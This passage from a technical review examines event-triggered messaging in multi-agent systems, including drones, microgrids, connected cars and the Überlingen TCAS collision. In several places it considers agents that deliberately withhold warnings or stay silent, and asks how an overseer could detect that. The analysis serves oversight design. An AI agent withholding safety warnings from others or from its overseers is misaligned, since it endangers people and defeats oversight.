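*A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to four microgrids (small power networks) linked by power lines. The agents were disconnected for only 23 percent of a 400-second run, and the deviations in phase and frequency stayed below 6 percent of their limits. In a comparison run with no communication, the estimation error passed its limit of 1 after 3.1 seconds, but no safety limit was exceeded until almost 150 seconds. The error limit was therefore very conservative,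 and the agents probably communicated far more than this run needed.

The proof depends on every agent reconnecting on time. As long as one agent is disconnected and its bound is at most 1, that bound covers the error of the whole group. Once all the agents are connected, their messages keep the error within the limit. If one agent stays offline after its bound has passed 1, because of a fault or because it withholds its messages, the group never becomes fully connected and neither part of the proof applies. Wei and colleagues also assume that the signals connected agents use to agree to leave arrive without delay, and defer delayed signals to future work.

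### Congestion when danger is greatest

None of these papers tests risk-triggered agents on a crowded radio channel, so how they would behave there is an inference. If an agent tolerates less error as its safety margin shrinks, it needs the most messages when it is in the most danger. Agents also often face danger together. Ten robots converging on one doorway all approach their limits at about the same time, so many of them may trigger messages at once.

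The microgrid simulation contains a mild case of this. The four agents disconnected together and restarted from the same value. Because of that shared value, the bounds of three of them followed the same curve, so those three reconnected and needed the channel at the same moment.

*AFRA* (2026) models agents that share one wireless channel without a scheduler. If two or more agents send messages in the same time slot, all of those messages fail. Suppose ten robots use such a channel. If each of the other nine sends in 2 percent of the slots, chosen at random, a robot's warning collides about 17 percent of the time. If danger makes the others send in 20 percent of the slots, the warning collides about 87 percent of the time. In the model, senders learn from acknowledgements before the next slot whether their messages got through, so they can try again. But robots that all try again immediately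 will collide again.

Lost warnings could then lead to still more messages, because the other robots' information gets older and their estimates of the danger rise.

Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022), in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus*, analysed message loss among agents that try to agree while random disturbances push them apart. Each agent sends a message when it has moved a fixed amount since the last event, and messages that overlap are lost. The *load* is the time one message takes divided by the mean gap between messages. At a load of 1, they estimated that three quarters of messages are lost. That estimate assumes that half of all gaps are longer than the mean, but this is true in general only of the median. Their formula gives about 86 percent for two agents. Agents that send on a timetable lose no messages at the same load.

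Event-triggering still kept the agents closer together when there were few of them and the load was low. The timetable did better at high loads, and with enough agents it did better at every load. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (2023) proves that the timetable also does better in large groups when messages arrive without delay. These results concern average disagreement in one simple system, not safety, but they show that an advantage proved for a single loop can disappear in a group.

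A scheduler could prevent collisions by deciding who sends. In Hashemi and Maity (2026), *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints*, the network can serve only a fixed number of agents at each step, so giving one agent a slot may leave another without one. In the simpler of their two schemes, each agent scores how much a message would help, and the agents with the highest scores get the slots. This scheme performed nearly as well as a central optimiser and needed much less computation.

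Both schemes minimise the expected total cost across all agents but do not guarantee safety. If the network has three slots and four robots are about to collide, one has to wait. The scores also have to reach the scheduler, and sending them over the same channel adds to the congestion. Reserved slots avoid both problems. If ten robots take turns in slots of 10 milliseconds, each gets a turn every tenth of a second, however many of them are in danger. But the channel has to keep those slots free even when no robot has anything to report.

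## Drones that report their position when a collision becomes likely

A drone without a reserved slot on the radio channel has to decide when a neighbour needs its position. In Book and Bradley's design, the receiver keeps clear of everywhere the sender could have reached since its last message. The sender estimates when that region will become too large to avoid and tries to send its position before then.

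### The region a silent drone could occupy

Each message gives the sender's position, velocity and acceleration. Until the next one arrives, the receiver predicts that the sender has kept flying in a straight line at its last reported velocity. In fact the sender may have accelerated in any direction, at up to 1.5 metres per second squared in the paper's simulations. The prediction can therefore be wrong by at most

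½ × maximum acceleration × staleness².

The receiver draws a sphere of this radius around the predicted position, and the sender must be somewhere inside it. The sphere is an estimate of the sender's *reachable set*, the set of all states a machine could have reached since its last known state. The radius is 0.75 metres after one second of silence, 3 metres after two and 18.75 metres after five, and it returns to zero when a new message arrives.

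The sphere is larger than it needs to be because the formula ignores the drones' top speed of 2 metres per second. A drone that was hovering when it last reported can be at most 8.7 metres away five seconds later, less than half the sphere's radius. Book and Bradley leave more realistic reachable sets to future work.

### A controller that backs away from silence

The receiver's controller uses a barrier function for each neighbour:

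h = (distance to the predicted position)² − (radius + 0.5)².

The extra half metre is the minimum separation allowed between drones. While h is at least zero, the receiver is at least half a metre outside the sphere, so it is at least half a metre from the neighbour, wherever in the sphere the neighbour is.

A drone steers by accelerating, which changes its velocity at once but its position only gradually. The controller therefore has to act before h gets close to zero, and its condition includes how quickly the fall in h is speeding up or slowing down:

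d²h/dt² + 4 × dh/dt + 2h ≥ 0.

Every tenth of a second, the controller looks for accelerations within the drone's limit that satisfy this inequality for every neighbour. It picks the one closest to the acceleration the drone would otherwise use, which in the simulations is towards the target it is chasing. A weaker constraint is meant to keep that target within the 4-metre range of the drone's sensors. The controller can break this constraint, with a penalty, but not the ones that prevent collisions.

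The longer a neighbour stays silent, the larger its sphere grows and the lower h falls, even if neither drone moves. Eventually the controller has to steer away. The receiver therefore treats silence as growing danger, whereas the safety officer in the warehouse would naturally read a blank screen as a sign of safety.

### The risk score

The sender knows when it last sent a message, so it can work out how large a sphere the neighbour is now avoiding. If r is the radius of that sphere and d is the distance between the drones, the *uncertainty risk* is

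r / (r + d).

The *kinematic risk* covers the drones' motion. It combines their closeness, the speed at which they are approaching and their acceleration towards each other, with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Closeness is

1 − ((d − 0.5) / d)²,

which is 1 at the minimum separation of half a metre and falls towards zero at long range. The total score combines the two risks as if they were independent chances of an accident:

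score = 1 − (1 − uncertainty risk) × (1 − kinematic risk).

Suppose two drones hover 4 metres apart. Their closeness is 0.234. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.6 gives a kinematic risk of 0.141, since the approach terms are zero. The score reaches the threshold of 0.4 when the uncertainty risk is 0.302, which happens at a radius of 1.73 metres, after about 1.5 seconds of silence. If the drones were flying straight at each other at top speed, a message would be due at that distance if the last one was at least 0.6 seconds old.

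The kinematic risk alone reaches 0.4 when two drones are within about 1.2 metres of each other, however they are moving, or within 2.7 metres if they are closing head-on at top speed. A new message does not lower this risk, so the drones then send one at every time step. The time step caps the rate at ten messages a second for each neighbour, whereas the point circling in the disc required ever more messages near the edge.

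At long range the score rises slowly, and for hovering drones more than about 30 metres apart the five-second heartbeat comes first.

The score omits the age of the sender's information about the neighbour, although it includes the age of the neighbour's information about the sender. If a neighbour last reported that it was hovering 8 metres away and has since approached without sending an update, the sender still scores the risk for a distance of 8 metres. The sender's controller has become more cautious, but the sender reports its own position no sooner than before.

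### What the theorem guarantees

Book and Bradley prove that no two pursuing drones ever come within half a metre of each other if three conditions hold. Every h must be at least zero at the start. The controller must satisfy its inequality for every neighbour at all times. Just after each message, h must not be falling faster than a fixed multiple of its own value.

The proof follows h from one message to the next. Between messages, the inequality keeps h from falling below zero, so the receiver stays at least half a metre outside the sphere that contains its neighbour. When a message arrives, the sphere shrinks to the neighbour's true position, which is already at least half a metre away, so the new h is also at least zero. The same argument then applies to every later interval.

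The theorem assumes its third condition without proof. A message can reveal that a neighbour has sped up towards the receiver, and h may then be falling much faster than the receiver had calculated. With the paper's settings, the multiple can be at most about 3.4. The condition fails if a message reveals that two drones less than about 2.4 metres apart are flying towards each other at top speed.

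The guarantee also depends on the drones' accelerations staying within the known limit. If a gust of wind accelerated a drone at 2 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, it could be 4 metres from its predicted position after two seconds, a metre outside its sphere.

The network must deliver every message immediately. A sender restarts its clock when it sends a message, not when the neighbour receives it, so if the message is lost, the sender wrongly treats the neighbour as up to date. For the hovering drones 4 metres apart, the next message would follow about 1.5 seconds after the lost one. By then the receiver's information would be 3 seconds old and the sphere's radius would be almost 7 metres.

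Finally, the drones must follow their trigger rule. The heartbeat is in the design partly for the proof, since Book and Bradley note that safety requires a finite limit on staleness. Bounded staleness is not enough to guarantee safety, although their abstract presents it as the condition. The proof also needs the controller to find a permitted acceleration at every moment, and a sphere that may grow to 18.75 metres can easily make that impossible. Book and Bradley acknowledge this problem, and the risk score is meant to prevent it.

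### Whether the message comes in time

The paper's settings are enough to check whether the score does this. For two hovering drones, the table gives the approximate times of three events, in seconds since the last message. The middle column assumes that the receiver is meant to stay in place and moves only when its controller requires it to.

| Distance | Message due | No permitted acceleration left | Sphere and margin reach a drone that stays put |
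|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 4 m | 1.52 | 1.35 | 2.16 |
| 8 m | 2.41 | 2.13 | 3.16 |
| 16 m | 3.59 | 3.31 | 4.55 |

At 2 metres the message comes just in time. At the longer distances the controller runs out of permitted accelerations 0.17 to 0.28 seconds before the message is due, so the theorem does not cover that interval. A threshold of 0.34 instead of 0.4 would be low enough in all four cases. Sending one message a second on a fixed schedule would also be frequent enough at 4 metres or more, but not at 2.

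A drone can run out of permitted accelerations even when no collision is near. The controller plans for a neighbour that has been accelerating towards the drone the whole time, but this neighbour is hovering. Even so, the proof no longer guarantees that the drone will avoid a collision. Book and Bradley do not report how often drones ran out of permitted accelerations in their simulations, or what the drones did next.

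Several neighbours make the problem worse. If a drone hovers midway between two silent neighbours, each 4 metres away, it cannot back away from one without approaching the other. When it first needs to move, after about 1.1 seconds, its controller has no options left.

Crowds cause such conflicts even when the drones have current information. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a drone's controller had no permitted action under a standard method in which each drone takes half the responsibility for avoiding each neighbour. When 50 drones converged on one point, this happened at about 121 control steps per drone, and 95.9 percent of the drones reached their destinations without a collision. With 150 drones, it happened at 242 steps per drone, and 91.6 percent arrived without a collision.

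The conflicts arise partly because every pair of drones adds a constraint, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of drones, while the number of commands that can satisfy them grows only in proportion to it. Zhong and colleagues added a constraint that encourages each drone to keep all its neighbours on the same side. With 150 drones, this cut the number of conflicts from 242 to 194 and raised the share of drones that arrived to 95.9 percent. Growing spheres would presumably add more conflicts.

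### What the simulations show

Book and Bradley ran 100 trials of each of three simulated chases: eight drones chasing eight targets, twelve chasing six, and sixteen chasing four. The table gives the average number of messages each drone sent per second.

| Scheme | 8 drones | 12 drones | 16 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time step | 70.0 | 110.0 | 150.0 |
| Five a second to each neighbour | 26.1 | 41.5 | 57.5 |
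| Own-state rule | 11.1 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| One a second to each neighbour | 6.7 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| Risk rule | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

None of these schemes produced a collision. The drones that used the risk rule finished the three chases in an average of 15.3, 12.8 and 11.0 seconds, at most 0.14 seconds slower than the fastest of the other four schemes. Sending fewer messages therefore reduced performance very little.

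The paper reports that the risk rule sent 77.5 percent fewer messages on average than the two timetables and the own-state rule, and 82.2 percent fewer when the average also includes drones that send at every time step. Both averages combine very different savings, such as about 91 percent against the faster timetable and only 64 percent against the slower one. The slower timetable is the most informative comparison because it sent the fewest messages of the alternatives and also had no collisions.

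With eight drones, the risk rule sent one message every 3.3 seconds on average for each sender and receiver. Book and Bradley did not test a timetable that slow, which would have been a harder test. Their results therefore do not show how much of the benefit comes from sending messages at the right moments and how much from these chases needing few messages.

They also argue that the advantage grows with the number of drones. The number of messages saved does grow, because there are more to save, but the percentage saved falls. Compared with sending one message a second, the saving was 68 percent with eight drones, 63 percent with twelve and 61 percent with sixteen. A risk-based rule should save a smaller share in a crowded chase, since the drones are closer together and in more danger.

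Book and Bradley also ran the chases without communication and counted 10, 80 and 100 collisions in the three sets of trials. They conclude that collisions are unavoidable when agents do not communicate. But these drones also flew without the safety controller, so the collision counts do not show the effect of silence alone. A better comparison would keep the controller running and stop only the messages. The drones would then have scattered as the spheres grew, and might have failed to catch their targets rather than collided.

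When eight drones made no attempt to avoid one another, there were ten collisions, so at least 90 of the 100 trials had none. This helps to show how demanding the test was. Zero collisions in 100 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent of trials, at the 95 percent confidence level. The larger chases are stronger evidence, but they are all simulations with perfect radio links.

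### When a neighbour stops sending

Suppose drone B reports that it is hovering 4 metres from drone A and then sends nothing more, either because its radio has died or because it is withholding messages. For 1.1 seconds A can stay where it is, because B could not have come close enough to endanger it. Then A's controller starts to move it away, and after about 1.35 seconds no permitted acceleration is strong enough to guarantee that A avoids a collision.

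Moving away sooner would only postpone the problem. If A had accelerated directly away from B at full power from the moment of the last message, B's sphere with its half-metre margin would still have reached A after about 3.5 seconds, because the radius grows at an increasing rate while A cannot exceed 2 metres per second. A would need to start at least 10.6 metres from B to stay outside the sphere for the full five seconds.

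The missing heartbeat reveals the problem after five seconds, which leaves time to act at long range but may be too late at 4 metres. If B began accelerating towards a stationary A just after B's last message, it would be within half a metre of A after 2.4 seconds. Book and Bradley chose the five-second interval to identify lost drones, not to prevent collisions at close range.

A shorter heartbeat interval would help, but it would also remove most of the saving. For the hovering pair at 4 metres, the interval would have to be under 1.35 seconds, which is close to the schedule of one message a second.

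Extra caution by the receiver also has limits, because wider margins take up space. In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, 50 simulated drones had to pass through a gate 2.31 metres wide, using information up to a quarter of a second old. With a required separation of 0.7 metres, 48 percent of them collided. Widening the separation to 0.9 metres raised this to 72 percent, and at 1.3 metres it was still 63 percent. The drones had no room to spread out, so their controllers had to relax their constraints more often, and did so where the drones were most tightly packed. The margin in these simulations was fixed, but a growing sphere also needs room.

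Improving the drones' predictions worked, but widening the margin did not. When each drone estimated a neighbour's current position by fitting a straight line to the neighbour's last four reports, only 3 percent collided. A different predictor assumed that neighbours would follow their planned routes at up to full speed, but the crowd was moving at about half that speed. The drones therefore gave way to neighbours that were not there, and most of them never reached the goal in these runs.

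### Making silence mean "no change"

Other designs try to make silence safe by limiting what a silent machine will do, rather than allowing for everything it could do. In *Event-triggered and distributed model predictive control for guaranteed collision avoidance* (Gräfe, Eickhoff and Trimpe, 2022), a few computers on the ground plan the paths of a larger number of drones. In each round, a trigger rule selects the drones that most need a new path, and all the computers receive the result. The other drones continue on their old paths, which the planners already know.

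Every path ends with the drone at a standstill. A drone that the trigger rule never selects therefore flies to the end of its path and hovers, and the planners keep the others clear of it. The proof that no drones collide holds for *any* trigger rule, so a bad rule leaves drones short of their targets but does not make them collide. In simulations, the method cut network traffic and computation by 60 percent, though it assumes that no messages are lost.

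*High-Speed Motion Planning for Aerial Swarms in Unknown and Cluttered Environments* (2024) extends the idea to lost messages. If a drone does not receive a nearby drone's path before planning its next one, it keeps to its last path, which also ends at rest. This is safe because the two drones planned their earlier paths on opposite sides of the same dividing planes.

Mayya and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, use reachable sets to calculate how long a robot can safely keep moving without new commands. A central computer sends each robot a velocity and a *safe time horizon*, which is how long the robot will stay outside every region the other robots could reach. If messages stop, the robot keeps its velocity for that long and then halts. They developed this for a remotely operated test bed at Georgia Tech, where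 robots had been stopping abruptly whenever a command failed to arrive.

Commitments let agents stay silent longer, but they can make a withheld warning more dangerous. In *Team-triggered coordination for real-time control of networked cyber-physical systems* (Nowzari and Cortés, 2014), each agent sends its neighbours a *promise*, a set of states within which it will remain. This set can be much smaller than the reachable set, so the neighbours can go longer without an update. An agent that breaks its promise must send a new one. If it sent its last promise too recently to send another, it sends a short warning, and the neighbours use the reachable set until the new promise arrives.

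If the agent withholds the warning, its neighbours rely on a promise that is already false, and they don't become more cautious until the promise expires or they ask for an update. In Book and Bradley's design, the sphere still contains a drone that has changed course without telling anyone, as long as the drone stays within its acceleration limit. This protects the receiver, but only while its controller can keep it outside the sphere.

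All four commitment-based designs also need machines that can stop and stay where they are. A multicopter can hover, but an aeroplane cannot, and a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the cars behind it.

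## Road vehicles and aircraft: routine signals with triggered warnings

Cars and aeroplanes often cannot stop and wait when a message fails to arrive, so their designers have them send a routine signal at all times and add a second exchange that starts only when danger appears. The routine signal uses more radio capacity than staying silent, but it gives other vehicles and an overseer fairly current information even when nobody has sent a warning.

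### Cars that ask about their blind spots

*SRA-CP* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme for *cooperative perception*, in which vehicles share what their sensors detect. This helps when, for example, a van blocks a left-turning driver's view of oncoming traffic but a car across the junction has a clear view.

Even a 5G network could not carry all the sensor data if every car in dense traffic shared it. One car can produce up to 2 megabytes of processed data per frame, or about 300 megabits a second. Most of the data would also be useless, since the same group had found earlier that only about 0.1 percent of driving scenarios need cooperation.

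The routine signal is therefore small. Each car constantly broadcasts its position, its velocity and a *coverage map*, which shows the parts of the surrounding ground it can see but not what is there. To draw the map, the car divides the ground into squares and follows a straight line from its laser scanner to each one. The more solid material the line crosses, the more likely it is that the car cannot see the square:

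probability that the square is hidden = 1 − exp(−λ × material along the line).

The designer chooses λ, which sets how strongly material blocks the view. If λ times the amount of material is 2, the probability that the square is hidden is 86 percent. Squares beyond the scanner's range count as hidden. To stop the map flickering, the car adds a square to its *blind zone* only if the square was hidden in enough of the last few frames.

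Most blind zones do not matter, such as the ground behind a lorry parked well away from the car's route. The car therefore estimates how dangerous each blind zone is and asks for help only when the estimate passes a threshold. To train and test the system, Liu and colleagues gave every object a risk score:

risk = 0.5 × closeness + 0.3 × relative speed + 0.2 × closeness to a junction.

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The two closeness terms fall exponentially with distance, and relative speed is expressed as a fraction of the largest speed difference in the scene.

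The speed term is flawed as printed because it subtracts speeds without regard to direction. If a car and an oncoming vehicle are both travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the difference is zero, although they are approaching each other at 100. A parked van could get the full 0.3. Liu and colleagues also refined the scores using expert knowledge, which may have corrected such cases. A neural network learns to predict the scores, so it may also underrate any danger for which the scores are too low.

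The paper is inconsistent about how a car scores a danger it cannot see. One passage describes a score for every location in the blind zone, but another describes one for each neighbouring vehicle in radio contact, which would leave out a pedestrian.

Once the estimate passes the threshold, the car looks for a neighbour whose coverage map includes the hidden area. It sends that neighbour its position, its blind zone and its risk estimates. The neighbour ranks the squares by how much they would help detection and how risky they are, then sends back data for as many of the top squares as bandwidth allows. If no neighbour can help, the car relies on its own sensors and may stop and keep looking.

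### How well the selected data worked

The tests used OPV2V, a public dataset of 73 simulated driving scenarios, each about 25 seconds long and recorded by two to seven connected vehicles. The scenarios include overtaking, merging, head-on encounters and unprotected junctions.

Liu and colleagues compared SRA-CP with full sharing, no sharing and three ways of choosing a fifth of the data to share. One of these, an earlier method called Where2comm, sends the squares that matter most for detection, without considering risk. The other two choose squares at random, one from all neighbours together and the other in equal shares from each.

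*Average precision* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many real objects a system finds and how many of its detections are correct. In the table, a detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share more than half of their combined volume. The last column covers objects with a risk score above 0.4.

| Method | Data sent | All objects | Riskiest objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 100% | 0.896 | 0.499 |
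| SRA-CP | 20% | 0.873 | 0.496 |
| Where2comm | 20% | 0.879 | 0.455 |
| Random squares | 20% | 0.816 | 0.369 |
| Equal shares | 20% | 0.816 | 0.357 |
| No sharing | 0% | 0.791 | 0.358 |

For the riskiest objects, a random fifth of the data was barely better than none, while the fifth that SRA-CP chose was almost as good as all of it. For objects in general, considering risk did not help, and Where2comm did slightly better by this measure.

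The paper reports a loss of less than 1 percent on safety-critical objects compared with full sharing. This holds only in percentage points: the largest loss across the risk levels and overlap requirements tested was 0.96 points, or about 1.1 percent of the full-sharing score. The paper also reports a 15 percent improvement over Where2comm, but the largest improvement in its tables is 12.6 percent.

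Its bandwidth figures conflict too. The abstract and results give SRA-CP's data volume as 20 percent of full sharing, but according to the introduction, the method reduces the volume "to 80%", which presumably should be "by 80%". The same sentence in the introduction gives the drop in average precision as 0.1, whereas the largest drop in the tables is about 0.02.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments tested which data to send, not when to ask for it. Each method had a fixed data budget, and the paper does not report how often cars requested data or failed to request data they needed. If only 0.1 percent of scenarios need cooperation, a good trigger could save far more than 80 percent of the bandwidth. But a trigger that often missed needed requests could reduce accuracy much more than the table shows.

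The paper is also inconsistent about whether the risky objects for testing were selected by their true risk scores or by the scores the system predicted. If predicted scores were used, the test would have left out dangerous objects that the system scored as harmless.

### Awareness messages and hazard warnings

Cars already on European roads use a simpler arrangement. *Cooperative Awareness Messages* (Bauder et al., 2023) reports that Volkswagen's connected cars in Europe use two message services from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). One service sends *awareness messages*, which give a vehicle's position, motion, size and type to everyone in radio range.

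The May 2026 version of ETSI's *TS 103 900* sets the trigger rule. A car sends an awareness message if, since its last one,

- its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees,
- it has moved more than 4 metres, or
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 metres per second.

Messages must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, and a car that meets none of these conditions still sends one every second. This regular message is a heartbeat, five times as frequent as the one in Book and Bradley's drones. If a car travels at a steady speed on a straight road and checks the conditions every 100 milliseconds, it sends a message every 300 milliseconds at 50 kilometres an hour and every 200 milliseconds at 108 kilometres an hour.

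On a congested radio channel, the minimum gap between messages can rise to one second. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour then covers 30 metres between messages instead of 6. The longer gap prevents the flood of messages that many vehicles could cause by triggering at once, but it also means that the information they share is most out of date in the heaviest traffic.

None of these conditions refers to danger. The receiver estimates the danger by comparing the sender's position and motion with its own, and may then warn its driver. A car can therefore help prevent a collision that its own systems have not predicted, by reporting its position.

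Vehicles signal danger with *hazard warnings*, which ETSI covers in a separate standard, last updated in 2024. A vehicle's software triggers a warning when it detects a hazard. *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* (2016) lists stationary vehicles, slow vehicles, emergency braking and bad weather among the first uses. The vehicle broadcasts the warning alongside its awareness messages for as long as the hazard lasts.

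The sender can update or cancel its warning, and another vehicle can send a *negation* to report that the hazard has gone. But no message corrects a missing warning unless another vehicle detects the hazard and sends its own warning.

### When an honest agent misses the danger

Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van, hidden from an approaching car. The car sends no hazard warning because it has detected no hazard. It has followed its trigger rule and withheld nothing, but its estimate of the danger is too low. Measures against withholding would not help, and an overseer who checked the car's records would find that it had applied the rule correctly to that estimate.

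Car B, coming the other way, can detect the child. With a *sender-held trigger*, B's software determines whether to send A a message. *Generation of Cooperative Perception Messages for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes such rules, which ETSI was then proposing. A car would report a detected object that had moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second or gone unreported for more than a second. B would therefore report the child without assessing whether A was in danger, but it would also report many things that A could already detect.

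B could save bandwidth by sending a message only when it judged that A was in danger. It would then need to estimate what A could see, where A was going and how fast. If B got any of these wrong, it might not warn A, even though it had seen the child clearly.

With a *receiver-held trigger*, as in SRA-CP, A decides whether to ask. A does not know about the child, but it can tell that it cannot see behind the van, so it can ask what is there.

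This method fails if A does not detect that its view is blocked, for instance because its scanner is faulty. It also fails if A gives the blind zone a low risk score, or if the only car with a clear view has no radio. If B has missed the child too, its reply will leave the child out even if it reports everything B detected.

Requesting a warning takes longer than sending one unprompted, because the request must arrive before the reply can start. A receiver-held trigger is therefore a poor choice for emergency braking, where the braking car detects the hazard before the car behind it has a reason to send a request. It is more suitable for dangers that arise from what the receiver cannot see.

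A receiver-held trigger also makes withholding easier to detect. If A asks and B does not reply, A can detect the missing reply, and so can an overseer who sees the request. With a sender-held trigger, a withheld warning leaves no unanswered request. But even with requests, B could leave the squares containing the child out of its reply, and a tight bandwidth limit could cause the same omission by accident.

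### How aircraft agree who climbs and who descends

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft constantly and coordinates with them when it detects a collision risk. TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers wrote rather than learned behavior, so its record is no evidence about whether trained agents would withhold warnings. The record does show what can happen when an overseer cannot see how automated systems have coordinated.

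On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), describes how the version of TCAS on both aircraft worked.

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose *transponders* automatically reply with information such as altitude. It tracks aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead (about 74 kilometres) and 9,000 feet above or below. Because it requests this information itself, it does not depend on another crew noticing a danger. But it cannot track an aircraft whose transponder is not working, however close that aircraft is.

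Every second, TCAS recalculates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point. If an aircraft is on course to pass too close, TCAS alerts the crew in two stages. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a *traffic advisory*, a warning to look out for the other aircraft, 48 seconds before the closest point. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin within five seconds.

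### The Überlingen collision

A Boeing 757 cargo plane was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers. Both were at about 36,000 feet, controlled by the air traffic centre in Zurich. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm at the Karlsruhe control centre reveals the conflict |
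| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed the first resolution advisories coordinated by their TCAS computers. If each aircraft had climbed or descended at the required 1,500 feet a minute after a five-second delay, they would have been roughly 1,500 feet apart at the time of the actual collision.

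The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. The Tupolev's crew was already starting to descend when the instruction to climb came. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew did not take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite instruction. Germany warned pilots in its published flight information that TCAS might coordinate with another aircraft without their knowledge.

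The pilots' rules were unclear. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS told pilots to follow its advisories even against a controller's clearance, but it also called the system a backup to air traffic control.

TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it had advised, but only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost together, and the altitudes stored by TCAS, in steps of 128 feet, never differed by more than one step before the collision. TCAS had detected the danger, but the conditions for a reversal were not met, so the crews received stronger versions of their original instructions. The reversal rule was too restrictive,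 and engineers had already developed a change to it before the accident. Eurocontrol found that with this change TCAS would have reversed the instructions, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had complied.

### What the controller could see

Johnson's (2004) *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* reconstructed the events from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. The controller had much less information about the aircraft's plans than their TCAS computers did.

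No automatic link to the ground was operating, so the controller's screen did not show that TCAS had issued any instructions. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds. The update at 21:35:12 showed the Boeing only 100 feet lower than before, which was within normal tolerance. The next update, eight seconds before the collision, was the first to show its descent clearly. By then he had turned to another screen to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen.

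The controller could learn about the advisories only from the pilots, by radio. The Boeing's crew reported their resolution advisory 23 seconds after it was issued, but he did not hear the report. Both pilots spoke at once, which made the beginning unintelligible, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus on another frequency.

Other safeguards had failed. The controller was working alone because his colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual collision alarm on his screen. An audible alarm went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it.

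In Karlsruhe, a computer used the aircraft's routine signals to detect the conflict 78 seconds before TCAS issued its first advisory. An overseer can likewise use routine position reports to check on triggered warnings. If the positions indicate a danger but no warning arrives, the overseer knows that the lack of a warning does not mean safety, even if the reason for the silence is unknown.

In this case the detection did not help. Karlsruhe's controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, where the direct lines were down for maintenance, but never got through. The rules required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller before acting outside their own area.

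### Should controllers see the advisories?

In 2004 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, start developing an automatic link to show resolution advisories to controllers. The controller gave his first instruction seven seconds before the advisories, so the link could not have prevented it. But his radar picture updated every 12 seconds, with an update due at 21:35:00. If the advisories had appeared in that update, he would have had three seconds to notice them before he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev to descend.

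The investigation's findings suggest two objections to the link. A busy controller might miss the display, as everyone in the room missed the alarm. The display could also give a false picture of what aircraft are doing, since it would have shown a climb instruction for an aircraft that was descending.

Automatically showing advisories to controllers could also make it unclear who was in charge. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller was no longer responsible for keeping an aircraft apart from others once it had left its assigned path to follow an advisory. The controller was not to alter its path after the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. An automatic display could arrive before that report, and even before the pilot had decided to comply, so the controller might be tempted to intervene.

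These objections are weaker if the display is meant only to stop controllers from giving instructions to climb or descend. Controllers would then need to know only that a new instruction might contradict TCAS, not whether the pilots had complied. Controllers would still have to see the display in time.

The BFU had already recommended a more direct remedy in October 2002, three months after the accident. It asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller told them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This would give the automated agreement priority over the human overseer in the last seconds before a possible collision, when the overseer's information is too old to rely on. Engineers can test fixed rules like those of TCAS in advance, as Eurocontrol did when it simulated this encounter, which makes such priority easier to justify. But TCAS's failure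 to reverse its instructions at Überlingen shows that a fixed rule can be wrong in a case its designers did not adequately cover.

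## Missing messages: how much loss a system survives and what silence reveals

Routine signals and triggered warnings help only if they arrive. Control theorists have calculated how many messages a system can lose and still remain stable, usually assuming that an attacker is jamming a radio channel with noise. Statisticians and economists have studied what a receiver should conclude when nothing arrives. Each line of work covers part of the problem of agents that withhold warnings, though neither is about such agents.

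### Limits on blocked messages

De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, considered a machine whose sensor and controller communicate over a channel that an attacker can block. They did not assume that blockages are random or regular, since an attacker can pick the worst moments. They only limited the total blocked time. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, use a later version of the model, which also limits how often blockages begin. In any period of length L,

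number of blockages that begin ≤ η + L/τ_D

total blocked time ≤ κ + L/T.

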